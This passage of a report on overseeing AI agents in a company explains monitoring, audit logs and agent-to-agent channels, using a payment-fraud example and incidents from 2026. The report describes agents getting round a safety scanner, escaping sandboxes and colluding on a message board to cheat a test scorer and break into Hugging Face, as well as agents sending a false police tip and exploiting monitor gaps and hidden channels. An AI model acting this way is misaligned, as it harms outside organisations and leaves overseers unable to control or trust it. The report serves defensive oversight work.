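Canale and Soulis caution that the last row overstates how well their program works. They had corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of the same cases, and it found two of the agents in only three out of five runs. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. It also scanned seconds after each agent started, whereas in a company it would scan once an hour.

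Whether a scan detects an agent depends heavily on timing. Many model services share network addresses with other sites, so the detector has to look up the service's name in the computer's temporary list of recent addresses. The name disappears from that list after one to five minutes, even if the connection stays open for hours. In another test, an agent that connected on and off showed up in 15 of 40 scans run at random times. If such an agent worked all day, eight independent scans would have about a 98% chance of finding it. A script that runs for five seconds a day would coincide with an hourly scan about once in two years.

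The detector also missed an agent in a virtual machine and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. The company can also check other records, such as the bills from model providers and the list of logins to the payment software. An agent appears in that list wherever it runs, unless it uses the buyer's login instead of its own.

Canale and Soulis also argue that unapproved agents could multiply, because agents create scripts and other agents. In their model, the number of unapproved programs grows exponentially if these programs produce new ones faster than the company retires old ones. If the programs produce new ones at a rate of 10% a month and the company retires 5% a month, the number doubles in about 14 months. If the company retires 15% a month, the number levels off. These rates are illustrative, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how fast such programs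 reproduce.

### From the 2024 proposal to current tools

Much of this follows a 2024 proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues to make AI agents more visible by combining agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring.

Companies have since built much of the first part. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that Microsoft put an identity service for agents into public preview in November 2025, and that Agentverse, a platform for running agents, had more than 36,000 agents in its register by early 2026. OpenTelemetry's conventions give the logs a common format, but Dey and Viradecha found that Agentverse offered no way to search its logs and kept them only for a limited, rolling period. A company that learned of a fraud in December could therefore find that the entries from November had been deleted.

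An identifier also doesn't establish who is responsible for an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and that somebody authorised it technically, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to a legal person. Inside one company, an owner's name in the inventory serves much the same purpose. The gap matters more when a false invoice comes from somebody else's agent.

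### Storage, privacy and tampering

Traces can grow fast because the harness usually resends the whole history to the model at each step. Suppose a batch takes 200 model calls and each adds 5 kilobytes. Storing every message once takes 1 megabyte, while storing the full input of every call takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) kilobytes, or about 100 megabytes. The harness can save most of that space by storing each message once and referring to it afterwards. Cutting off long messages also saves space, but the missing part may contain hidden instructions.

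The text is also the most sensitive part of the trace. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data, which is one reason to leave message recording off by default. But the company needs to know what the agent read, so keeping no record of the messages would be a mistake. It can leave the email in the mail archive, under the archive's access rules, and put only the email's number and a fingerprint of its contents in the trace. The company has to keep both the email and the trace long enough for a supplier to notice a missing payment.

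Passwords and keys do not belong in the trace, since anyone who can read the trace could use them. Agent Detector masks keys in known formats, passwords in web addresses and the values of settings whose names suggest a secret. Such a filter will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Logging the model's request before the harness attaches the key is safer.

An attacker may want to delete or forge log entries. In Agent Detector, the user must acknowledge a notice about unapproved tools, and the computer logs the acknowledgement under the user's own account. Canale and Soulis point out that any program running under that account can write the same entry, so the entry does not prove that a person read the notice. They advise accepting scan results only if the system account wrote them. Each scan writes a summary even when it finds nothing, so a missing summary shows that somebody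 has removed or broken the detector.

For the same reason, the payment agent should not have permission to write to its own trace. The harness can send each entry immediately to another machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. It can also include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that deleting an entry later leaves a mismatch in the next. These measures protect entries after the harness has written them, but they don't correct entries that were false when written.

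### Repair after the fact

A perfect trace would not have stopped the payment to the false account. Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, argues that logging a failure provides insight but does not restore correctness or safety, and that tools for observing agents are designed to review what has already happened. The same records can support a faster response if a monitor assesses them while the agent is running, but in the Brandt case nobody looked at them until December.

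How much the company can repair depends partly on what it recorded. The engineer can restore Brandt's account number only if the register or the trace of run 0219 kept the old value. He can reopen order 4711 and the two other orders because the traces list them. The clerk then has to pay all three again and ask the bank to recover the first payments, which it may no longer be able to do.

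## Monitoring actions in time to intervene

Suppose the bank collected the false Brandt payment at 4:00 on that Monday afternoon in November. The clerk had approved it at 9:10 that morning, so an alarm in the next six hours and fifty minutes could still have saved the €38,200. An alarm on the previous Friday, when the purchasing agent changed Brandt's account number, could also have saved the two other payments.

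A monitor is a person or program that judges an agent's actions and can raise an alert or pause the agent. It prevents a loss only if every step in a chain works:

1. The monitor receives the action. The share of actions it receives is its coverage.
2. The monitor flags the action if it is harmful. The share of harmful actions it flags, out of those it receives, is its detection rate. It also flags some harmless actions, and these are false alarms.
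3. The alert reaches a person or program that can stop the agent.
4. That person or program acts before the harm is done.

As a rough formula:

```
share of harm prevented = share of actions the monitor receives
                        × share of harmful ones it flags
                        × share of flags acted on in time
```

A company that achieves 90% on each line prevents about 73% of the harm. Even a perfect detector prevents no harm if its alerts go to a mailbox nobody reads. The company should send alerts to both the clerk, who can ring Brandt to ask about a new bank account, and the engineer, who can stop the agent.

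### Single actions and whole sequences

The four rules in the payment software check one payment at a time, and the false payment to Brandt satisfied them all. The change to the register could also have looked routine, since suppliers do change banks. The sequence of events should have caused suspicion. An email announced a new account, an agent entered it without a telephone call, and another agent paid into it on the next working day. A monitor can catch this only if it receives the traces of both agents and can link them.

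OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in a limited internal trial of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the agent tried to get other systems' private solutions to its task. When an automatic scanner blocked the attempt, the agent disguised the blocked material so the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but a monitor that read the whole run would have had plain evidence, because the agent wrote, both to its user and in its reasoning, that it was working around the scanner.

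A long run can also give a monitor more time. In another internal test, the same model worked for about an hour before it got past its sandbox and published a result on a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point. A sequence monitor could notice the pattern in an hour of attempts. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but by then other people had seen the method, and they went on to use it.

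Checks on single actions are more likely to cause a needless pause in longer runs. Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, and each flag pauses the agent. The chance of at least one needless pause is about 5% in a run of 50 actions and 63% in a run of 1,000. A monitor that reads the whole run has the context to avoid some of these pauses. For example, opening a two-year-old order looks odd until the monitor finds the invoice that refers to that order.

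The pattern in a sequence of actions may not be clear until the last step, which may be the payment itself. A check on that single action can block it before it takes effect, so the company needs to check both individual actions and sequences.

### Fixed rules and model-based judges

A monitor can apply fixed rules, such as "flag any payment to an account that changed in the last 30 days". This rule takes almost no compute, gives the same answer every time and would have flagged the Brandt payment. It would also flag payments to every supplier that really had changed banks. A rule can't catch what its author didn't think of, and a persistent agent may find the gap, as happened with OpenAI's scanner.

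A model-based judge is a second model that reads the trace and assesses whether the agent is doing what its user wanted. It may recognise a kind of fraud that nobody has written a rule for. But it costs more to run than fixed rules, and it may give different verdicts on the same trace. It also reads the same email as the agent, so instructions hidden in the email can mislead it too, especially if it is a copy of the agent's own model.

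Large monitoring systems use rules to narrow down the material and a model to judge what remains. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases after Claude models had broken into real organisations during security exercises. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken people about 450 working years at five minutes each. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe.

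Anthropic had widened its search because its July scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed a set in which the models also had internet access. The company came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found in it a break-in from January. A better judge would not have caught the break-in, because the judge never received those transcripts.

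Judges can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI does this with its internal agents because the reasoning may reveal goals that the actions alone do not. Monitoring based on this reasoning has become less effective for some newer models, so the judge should also use the tool calls and their results to compare what the agent did with what its user asked for.

### False alarms among a million actions

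Suppose a monitor watches agents that together take one million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A person needs five minutes to review each alert.

```
harmful actions flagged  = 10 × 0.90         = 9
harmless actions flagged = 999,990 × 0.001   ≈ 1,000
review time              = 1,009 × 5 minutes ≈ 84 hours a day
```

Fewer than one in a hundred of the monitor's alerts is real, even though the monitor sounds accurate. Reviewing them all takes more than ten full-time people, each of whom sees nearly a hundred alerts a day, with about one real case among them. The cause is the low base rate of harmful actions. Harmless actions outnumber them 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on harmless actions produces far more false alerts than real ones.

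Raising the detection rate doesn't reduce the reviewers' workload. At 99%, the monitor flags 9.9 harmful actions on average and the review still takes 84 hours. Cutting false alarms to 0.01% would reduce it to about nine hours. A second judge that checks the alerts can reduce it further. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the correct alerts, about 19 alerts a day remain, including 8.55 of the ten harmful actions on average. One person can review them in an hour and a half. This assumes that the second judge's mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. If both tend to misjudge the same actions, the gain is smaller.

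Now suppose the monitor receives only 75% of the actions. Expected detections fall from 9 to 6.75. False alarms also fall by a quarter, to about 750, and review time falls to 63 hours. The alerts are as accurate as before, so the reviewers have no sign that anything is wrong.

Even 6.75 may be too high, because it assumes that harmful actions are as common in the watched part as in the rest. If half of them happen in the unwatched quarter, the monitor catches 4.5. This could easily happen if a fraudster learns which agent has no monitor, or if an agent looks for a route without one.

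The payment agent works on a much smaller scale. It processes perhaps 50 invoices a day with ten actions each, so the same monitor would raise a false alarm once every two working days, or about 125 a year. Checking them would take ten hours of the clerk's time. Without a check, the agent makes two wrong payments a year, so she would still see about 70 false alarms for each real one, but she has time to look into all of them.

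### OpenAI's monitoring and its cost

After the incidents in its internal trial, OpenAI suspended access to the long-running model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. It checks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the run and can resume it if the alarm was false.

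OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the agent explored its user's other machines for no good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter other employees' machines. How serious this is depends on what the machines contain. OpenAI gave no detection rate, and a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour, so the test supports the claim that detection improved but does not show by how much. The company also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access, which is encouraging, though such a report might not include circumventions that the monitor missed.

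The user knows the task best, but she may not judge a serious alarm reliably because she also wants the task finished. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a monitoring system that leaves this judgment to other people. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity.

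If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is a good default because an unfinished investigation is not a reason to keep the agent running. But people still have to carry out the pause, and if both half-hours run their full length, the agent may continue for an hour after the system first detected something. The payment agent processes a batch of fifty invoices in about 17 minutes, so the company would need a faster response.

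In August, OpenAI also expanded what it monitors. It had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, and had not monitored every run with tools. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring of all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) that involve tools. After concluding on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

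OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. Because the 20% comes on top of the monitored work, monitoring would take about a sixth of a cluster that ran only these models and their monitor, not the fifth given in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). According to eWeek, a spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers.

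Monitoring the payment agent at the same ratio would be cheap. If the company pays €500 a month to run the model, monitoring would add €1,200 a year, while a single wrong payment costs €40,000. The added cost matters more to a developer whose main expense is computing power.

### METR's audit of the monitoring

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside check on OpenAI's coverage just before the August expansion. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, mainly wanted to estimate what fraction of agent activity OpenAI monitored and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitor. From 21 July to 11 August, they had access to OpenAI's code, its internal documents and the monitor's instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

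Press reports give the range as 75% to 94%. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), this covers only internal agent traffic through the Responses API, which programs use to reach OpenAI's models, and only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. METR attached substantial uncertainty to the estimate in both directions. For internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%.

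All these percentages describe traffic that was eligible for monitoring and do not measure how often the monitor recognised a harmful action. In the example of a million actions a day, increasing coverage from 75% to 94% would raise expected detections from 6.75 to 8.46.

The audit also found ways an agent could have reduced that coverage. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, one vulnerability could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from the monitor, and two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. Another flaw could in principle have let Codex agents take any action open to the user running them. The reports describe no agent that did any of this. The flaws still make the percentages less reassuring, because coverage of ordinary traffic is weak evidence that the monitor would catch an agent able to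 hide its actions. The payment agent should not have permission to change its monitor's settings, just as it should not have permission to write to its own trace.

The audit assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, so it is limited as evidence about the present. OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, and that OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. The evaluators could not disclose those redactions on their own. Even so, two outsiders who had read the code are a better source on what the monitoring covers than OpenAI's own posts.

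### Weeks between action and discovery

Two other cases from 2026 show how long an agent's action can go unnoticed when nothing raises an alert at the time.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models taking unintended actions, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around restrictions on data. The company judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

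In the other case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past blocks on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The dates below come from the police, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, and from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises.

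| | False police tip | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 18 July | 19 June |
| Developer discovers it | 28 September, after 72 days | By 12 August, after at most 54 days |
| Developer notifies the organisation | 7 October, 9 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days later |

(The total for Medicare is 83 days by the Australian calendar. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date in the United States.)

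The police's spam filter caught the false tip before any investigator saw it. The developer took ten weeks to find out that its model had sent the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable.

OpenAI found the Medicare access during a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then emailed a public mailbox for security tips. The agency's staff checked it once a day and got to the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Another week passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. Delays can therefore also occur after detection, and the recipient of an alert may be partly to blame.

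Stopping an agent can be much faster than noticing that it needs to be stopped. According to *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, the AISI alert of July 2026 came up to three days after the behaviour began, but staff then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity six days after the attack ended, going by the dates in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In these cases, faster detection would have gained more time than faster shutdown.

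Anthropic now has tools that automatically detect and block behaviour like the false tip, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report. The company has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, Search Engine Journal reports.

### Whether monitoring reduces risk

Monitoring can prevent harm as well as detect it if the monitor can trigger an intervention. The common objection that monitoring only detects harm does apply to the false tip, which was discovered in September, too late to affect a message sent in July. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the term risk mitigation for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. A monitor that holds a suspicious payment until the clerk has looked at it meets that definition. A late alert meets it only in part, because it comes too late to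 stop the payment that triggered it, though it can prevent later ones to the same account.

For the payment agent, with two wrong payments of €40,000 a year and a detection rate of 90%, the difference looks like this:

| Arrangement | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|
| No monitor | €80,000 |
| Alerts that the clerk reads after the bank has collected the money | €80,000, less whatever the bank recovers |
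| Automatic hold, all payments watched | €8,000 |
| Automatic hold, 75% of payments watched | €26,000 |

The detection rate is the same in the last three rows, but the loss depends on whether the response comes in time and how many payments the monitor receives.

When the response to an alert is automatic, each false alarm interrupts real work. The company can limit the disruption by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. If the signal is weak, the payment software holds one payment for an hour or two, which no supplier will notice. If the signal is strong, such as several suppliers' payments going to the same new account, the monitor pauses the agent. At a million actions a day, pausing on every first alert would cause about 1,000 needless pauses, so a second judge should examine the alert before anything stops.

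Holding payments works because they spend hours in a queue. An email that sends Brandt's prices to a competitor does its damage within seconds, so the monitor would have to judge it before it was sent. The Eurasia Review article proposes that, in military systems, accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. The same test is useful here, and a monitor that passes it for payments may fail it for email.

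A different criticism is that monitoring is currently too weak to rely on heavily. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, a December essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. On this view, people cannot contain or control an AI system if they cannot see what it is doing.

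The delays in the Medicare and police cases support the claim about detection. They do not show that detection is further behind than containment, because the agents in both cases also misused their internet access. OpenAI has since invested heavily in detection, but no outsider has published a detection rate for the new system, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap remains. Some containment also works without monitoring, contrary to the claim that nobody can contain what they can't see. A virtual machine without a network device cuts the agent off from the internet whether or not anyone is watching. But the payment agent's path to the bank has to stay open, so the company has to watch the payments that go through it.

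## Channels between agents and to the outside world

The path to the bank is one of the payment agent's several channels. A channel is any route by which an agent exchanges information with another agent, a person or an outside system. Each channel can bring in a false instruction or leak a confidential price, so the company needs a complete list of them.

| Channel | Example in the company | Who can put text into it |
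|---|---|---|
| Tool connection | Order database | Whoever can edit the records behind the tool |
| Message to another agent | The purchasing agent reports that an order is ready to pay | The other agent, and anyone who has misled it |
| Shared files and memory | Supplier register, file of notes | Every agent and employee with write access |
| Email and chat with people | Invoices, questions to the clerk | Anyone with an email address |
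| Web request | A supplier's online price list | The site's owner, and sometimes its visitors |

The Brandt fraud passed through two of these channels, the supplier register and an email to the purchasing agent. In its message to the payment agent, the purchasing agent wrote only that order 4711 was ready to pay, so someone who read every such message would have found nothing wrong.

### What MCP and A2A carry

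Much of this traffic now uses two protocols, or sets of rules for exchanging data. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to tools and data. The order database has an MCP server, a program that offers a list of functions. The harness fetches the list, passes it to the model and sends the model's calls to the server in a standard format. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP software kits, four times the number at the start of the year.

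The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents with each other, including those from different vendors. According to its specification, it lets agents discover each other's abilities, agree on formats and work on shared tasks without seeing each other's internal workings. Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation. Dey and Viradecha report that version 1.0 came out in April 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

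Both protocols leave much of the security to the builder. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and defines it only for connections over HTTP, the protocol that websites use. The Model Context Protocol (2026) revision of 28 July recommends but does not require that clients identify themselves with each request. An MCP server therefore can't count on knowing which agent is calling.

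The same revision removed sessions from MCP. A server that needs to keep data between calls now issues a handle, a reference that the agent sends back with later calls. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) points out that this makes stored data easier to audit, because the handle appears in the calls. But if the payment agent passed its handle to the purchasing agent, both could use the same stored data unless the server checked which agent was sending it.

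The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project is phasing out the protocol's own logging function. The project says the function will work for at least another twelve months but that new software shouldn't adopt it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The AI Alliance, an industry group, lists OpenTelemetry and a program's ordinary error output as the replacements, so the builder has to set up logging.

An early version of A2A's specification requires the receiving agent to check a credential with every request, but the protocol does not cover how the sender obtains one. An agent that needs permission in the middle of a task can mark the task as waiting for authorisation. If the agent that set the task is working for another agent, it can mark its own task the same way, and so on up the chain to a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes the current draft, which does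 not define what the resulting authorisation covers, how long it is valid or how to revoke it. The company has to set these terms itself, for example that the clerk's approval covers one payment of €38,200 to one account until five o'clock.

These omissions are understandable, since a protocol meant for thousands of companies can hardly set each company's payment rules. But connecting two agents takes an afternoon, and the connection works just as well if nobody has settled these questions.

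### Channels nobody designed

Any place that two agents can both write to and read is a channel, whatever its purpose. Examples include a comment field in an order database and a shared calendar. An agent can also pass on information without deliberately writing anything. If a service shows its users a list of recently fetched files, one agent's ordinary downloads are visible to the others.

If *n* agents can all use a single shared place, it connects *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of them, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and 719,400 for 1,200. It also connects agents that never run at the same time, because one can read what another left there earlier.

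For each service the agent can reach, the company should therefore ask what the agent can write there, who can read it and how long it stays. The company can't learn this from its network rules, because every agent involved may be using a permitted destination.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In 2026 OpenAI had such a channel in its research environment. Each agent had its own sandbox, many had no internet access, and OpenAI intended most of the agents to work separately. To let agents install software, OpenAI ran an internal package server, like the one in the company's drawing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the server was there so that sandboxes would not contact public software sources directly. Many of the agents used the same login for it.

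On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not get a file it needed. It left a note on the package server asking whether another agent had the file. The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own. They used the login OpenAI had given them and did not exploit any flaw. By 26 May some agents had also used the server to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. Around that time an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

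On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on the server. A security alert the next day led responders to discover that agents in a cyber evaluation were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI then revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt the server, which also erased the messages. The people leading this response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They restarted the evaluations on 7 July with a shared server still in place.

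In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee, describes what the agents did next. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on the package server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

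The agents divided up the work. One with a large remaining budget took over from the agent that had started the board. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced to it. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that single agents could not have reached, often because some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

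The agents did all this to cheat on the test. They soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each string, so they looked for ways to deceive it and searched Hugging Face for clues. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

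Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production system, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. From 13 July they turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator rights there. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs.

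Some agents that found the board refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another paused because, according to its written reasoning, it had no authorisation to act against Hugging Face. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent carried on as if someone with authority had approved the action. The board gave agents no way to tell who was entitled to approve anything, so a written approval from another agent had the same effect as one from a person.

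Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents would have had less reason to look for help if their tasks had been solvable, or if they had had an accepted way to report unsolvable ones. But the board let them combine their work, so closing it would have limited the damage even if the tasks had stayed the same.

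The counts are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Their account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain. They had six days at OpenAI and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, for most of the reading. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes anything else it removed that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own account is the only source for the events of May.

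### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and blocked ExploitGym from running. It moved all work in that research environment into microVMs, which at first had no outbound network access, and later removed the package server from the environment.

In the longer term, OpenAI plans to have two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so that if one fails, the other still blocks access to the outside. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can still reach. It is also training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and rewarding them for stopping when a task is broken.

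OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about the next incident, because the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this one. Preliminary experiments that changed the models' harness and instructions are more informative. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the harness and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, neither of which the evaluations had used. This very large reduction required no change to the models themselves, though models can still disregard instructions.

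Much of the damage could have been avoided without new technology. Staff had seen the message board in late May and again on 27 June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed warnings. A written rule that agents may communicate only through an approved tool would have made the first note a reportable violation instead of a curiosity.

### Declared channels and a broker

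The company can adopt that rule for its own agents, which means blocking every channel that is not on its list. For the purchasing agent, which approves orders, and the payment agent, the list has one entry. All messages between them go through a broker, a program that checks each message and delivers it only to the agent it is for. Messages have fixed fields and no room for free text:

```
type        order approved
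from        purchasing agent, run 0219, for the buyer
to          payment agent, run 0031
order       4711
amount      €38,200
register    Brandt, entry version 7
```

The harness fills in the sender line and signs the message, so the model can't impersonate another agent. The line identifies the run as well as the agent, because ten copies of the purchasing agent may be working at once and only one may have read a fraudulent email. The broker records every handoff in a log that neither agent can change.

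With these records, the company can apply the old accounting rule that nobody may both set up a payee and approve the payment. Run 0219 had changed Brandt's account number and approved the order. If the register stores the run behind each change, the broker can detect the overlap and hold the message until the clerk has phoned Brandt. This requires agents to have separate logins, which many of OpenAI's agents did not have. A fraudster could get around the rule by using one run to change the account and another to approve the order, so the rule should cover every account that an agent has changed and no person has confirmed.

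| Event | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The purchasing agent adds "urgent, skip the register check" | Fixed fields, because the message has no place for it |
| It writes the same words in the order's comment field | The list of channels, if the harness removes comments before the payment agent reads the order |
| Another program sends an approval in its name | The signed identifier |
| One run changes an account and approves the order | The log of handoffs, compared with the register |
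| A misleading email gets it to approve an order for goods nobody needs | None of these |

In the last case the message is correctly formatted and the money goes to a genuine supplier, so a person still has to look at large orders. Fixed fields also leave some room for hidden messages. Reid and colleagues list hidden coordination between agents among the failures that could defeat monitoring. If the purchasing agent could freely choose the cents in each amount, every handoff could carry one of 100 values, or about 6.6 bits. Fifty handoffs a day would carry about 330 bits, enough for about 40 characters, while a single free-text message can carry thousands of characters.

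The broker is itself a weak point because every agent can write to it. OpenAI's package server was also an intermediary meant to keep agents away from the outside world. The broker should therefore not let agents browse or search messages, should delete each message after delivery and should have no internet connection. Keeping the broker simple also helps. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the new MCP puts information in request headers that a gateway can use for authorisation, and carries identifiers that link related calls for an audit.

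Fixed fields also make the agents less flexible. If Brandt delivers half an order, the purchasing agent has no field for that and must refer the matter to the clerk. This matters little in accounts payable but more in research or programming, where agents benefit from free discussion. OpenAI still trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool and does not consider communication between agents harmful in itself. A company whose agents do research or programming could allow free text but keep the single route, the identifiers and the log.

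### One company, several companies, the open internet

All of these measures assume that the company controls both agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that interacting agents can be assumed to share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

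Suppose the payment agent receives a suspicious request from another agent. What the company can do about it depends on the setting.

| | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other agent | The company's purchasing agent | Brandt's sales agent on a trading platform | An unknown agent that writes to the company |
| Read its trace | Yes | Only if the platform's rules provide for it | No |
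| Stop it | Yes | Ask Brandt or the platform | No |
| Change its permissions | Yes | On the platform, through the operator | No |
| Refuse its messages | Yes | Yes, within the rules | Yes |

The company can always restrict its own agent, so the last row hardly changes. Control over the other side moves first to the platform and then, in the open setting, largely to shared infrastructure and collective action. Under federated governance, before the company connects anything, it should negotiate which records Brandt must keep, how quickly Brandt must answer a query, and who can suspend an agent at night. Reid and colleagues add that members of such an arrangement may have conflicting incentives. Brandt, for example, gains if its sales agent gets invoices paid early.

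A system can also change setting while it is running. OpenAI governed every agent in its evaluation and could have stopped them all on any day in July. Once the agents were acting on the internet, Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion and cut off access by itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

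Reid and colleagues present an analytical framework but do not measure how often each kind of failure occurs. The framework is most useful as a test before deployment. If the company can't tell which setting a channel belongs to, it should treat the channel as open.

### How agents identify themselves to outsiders

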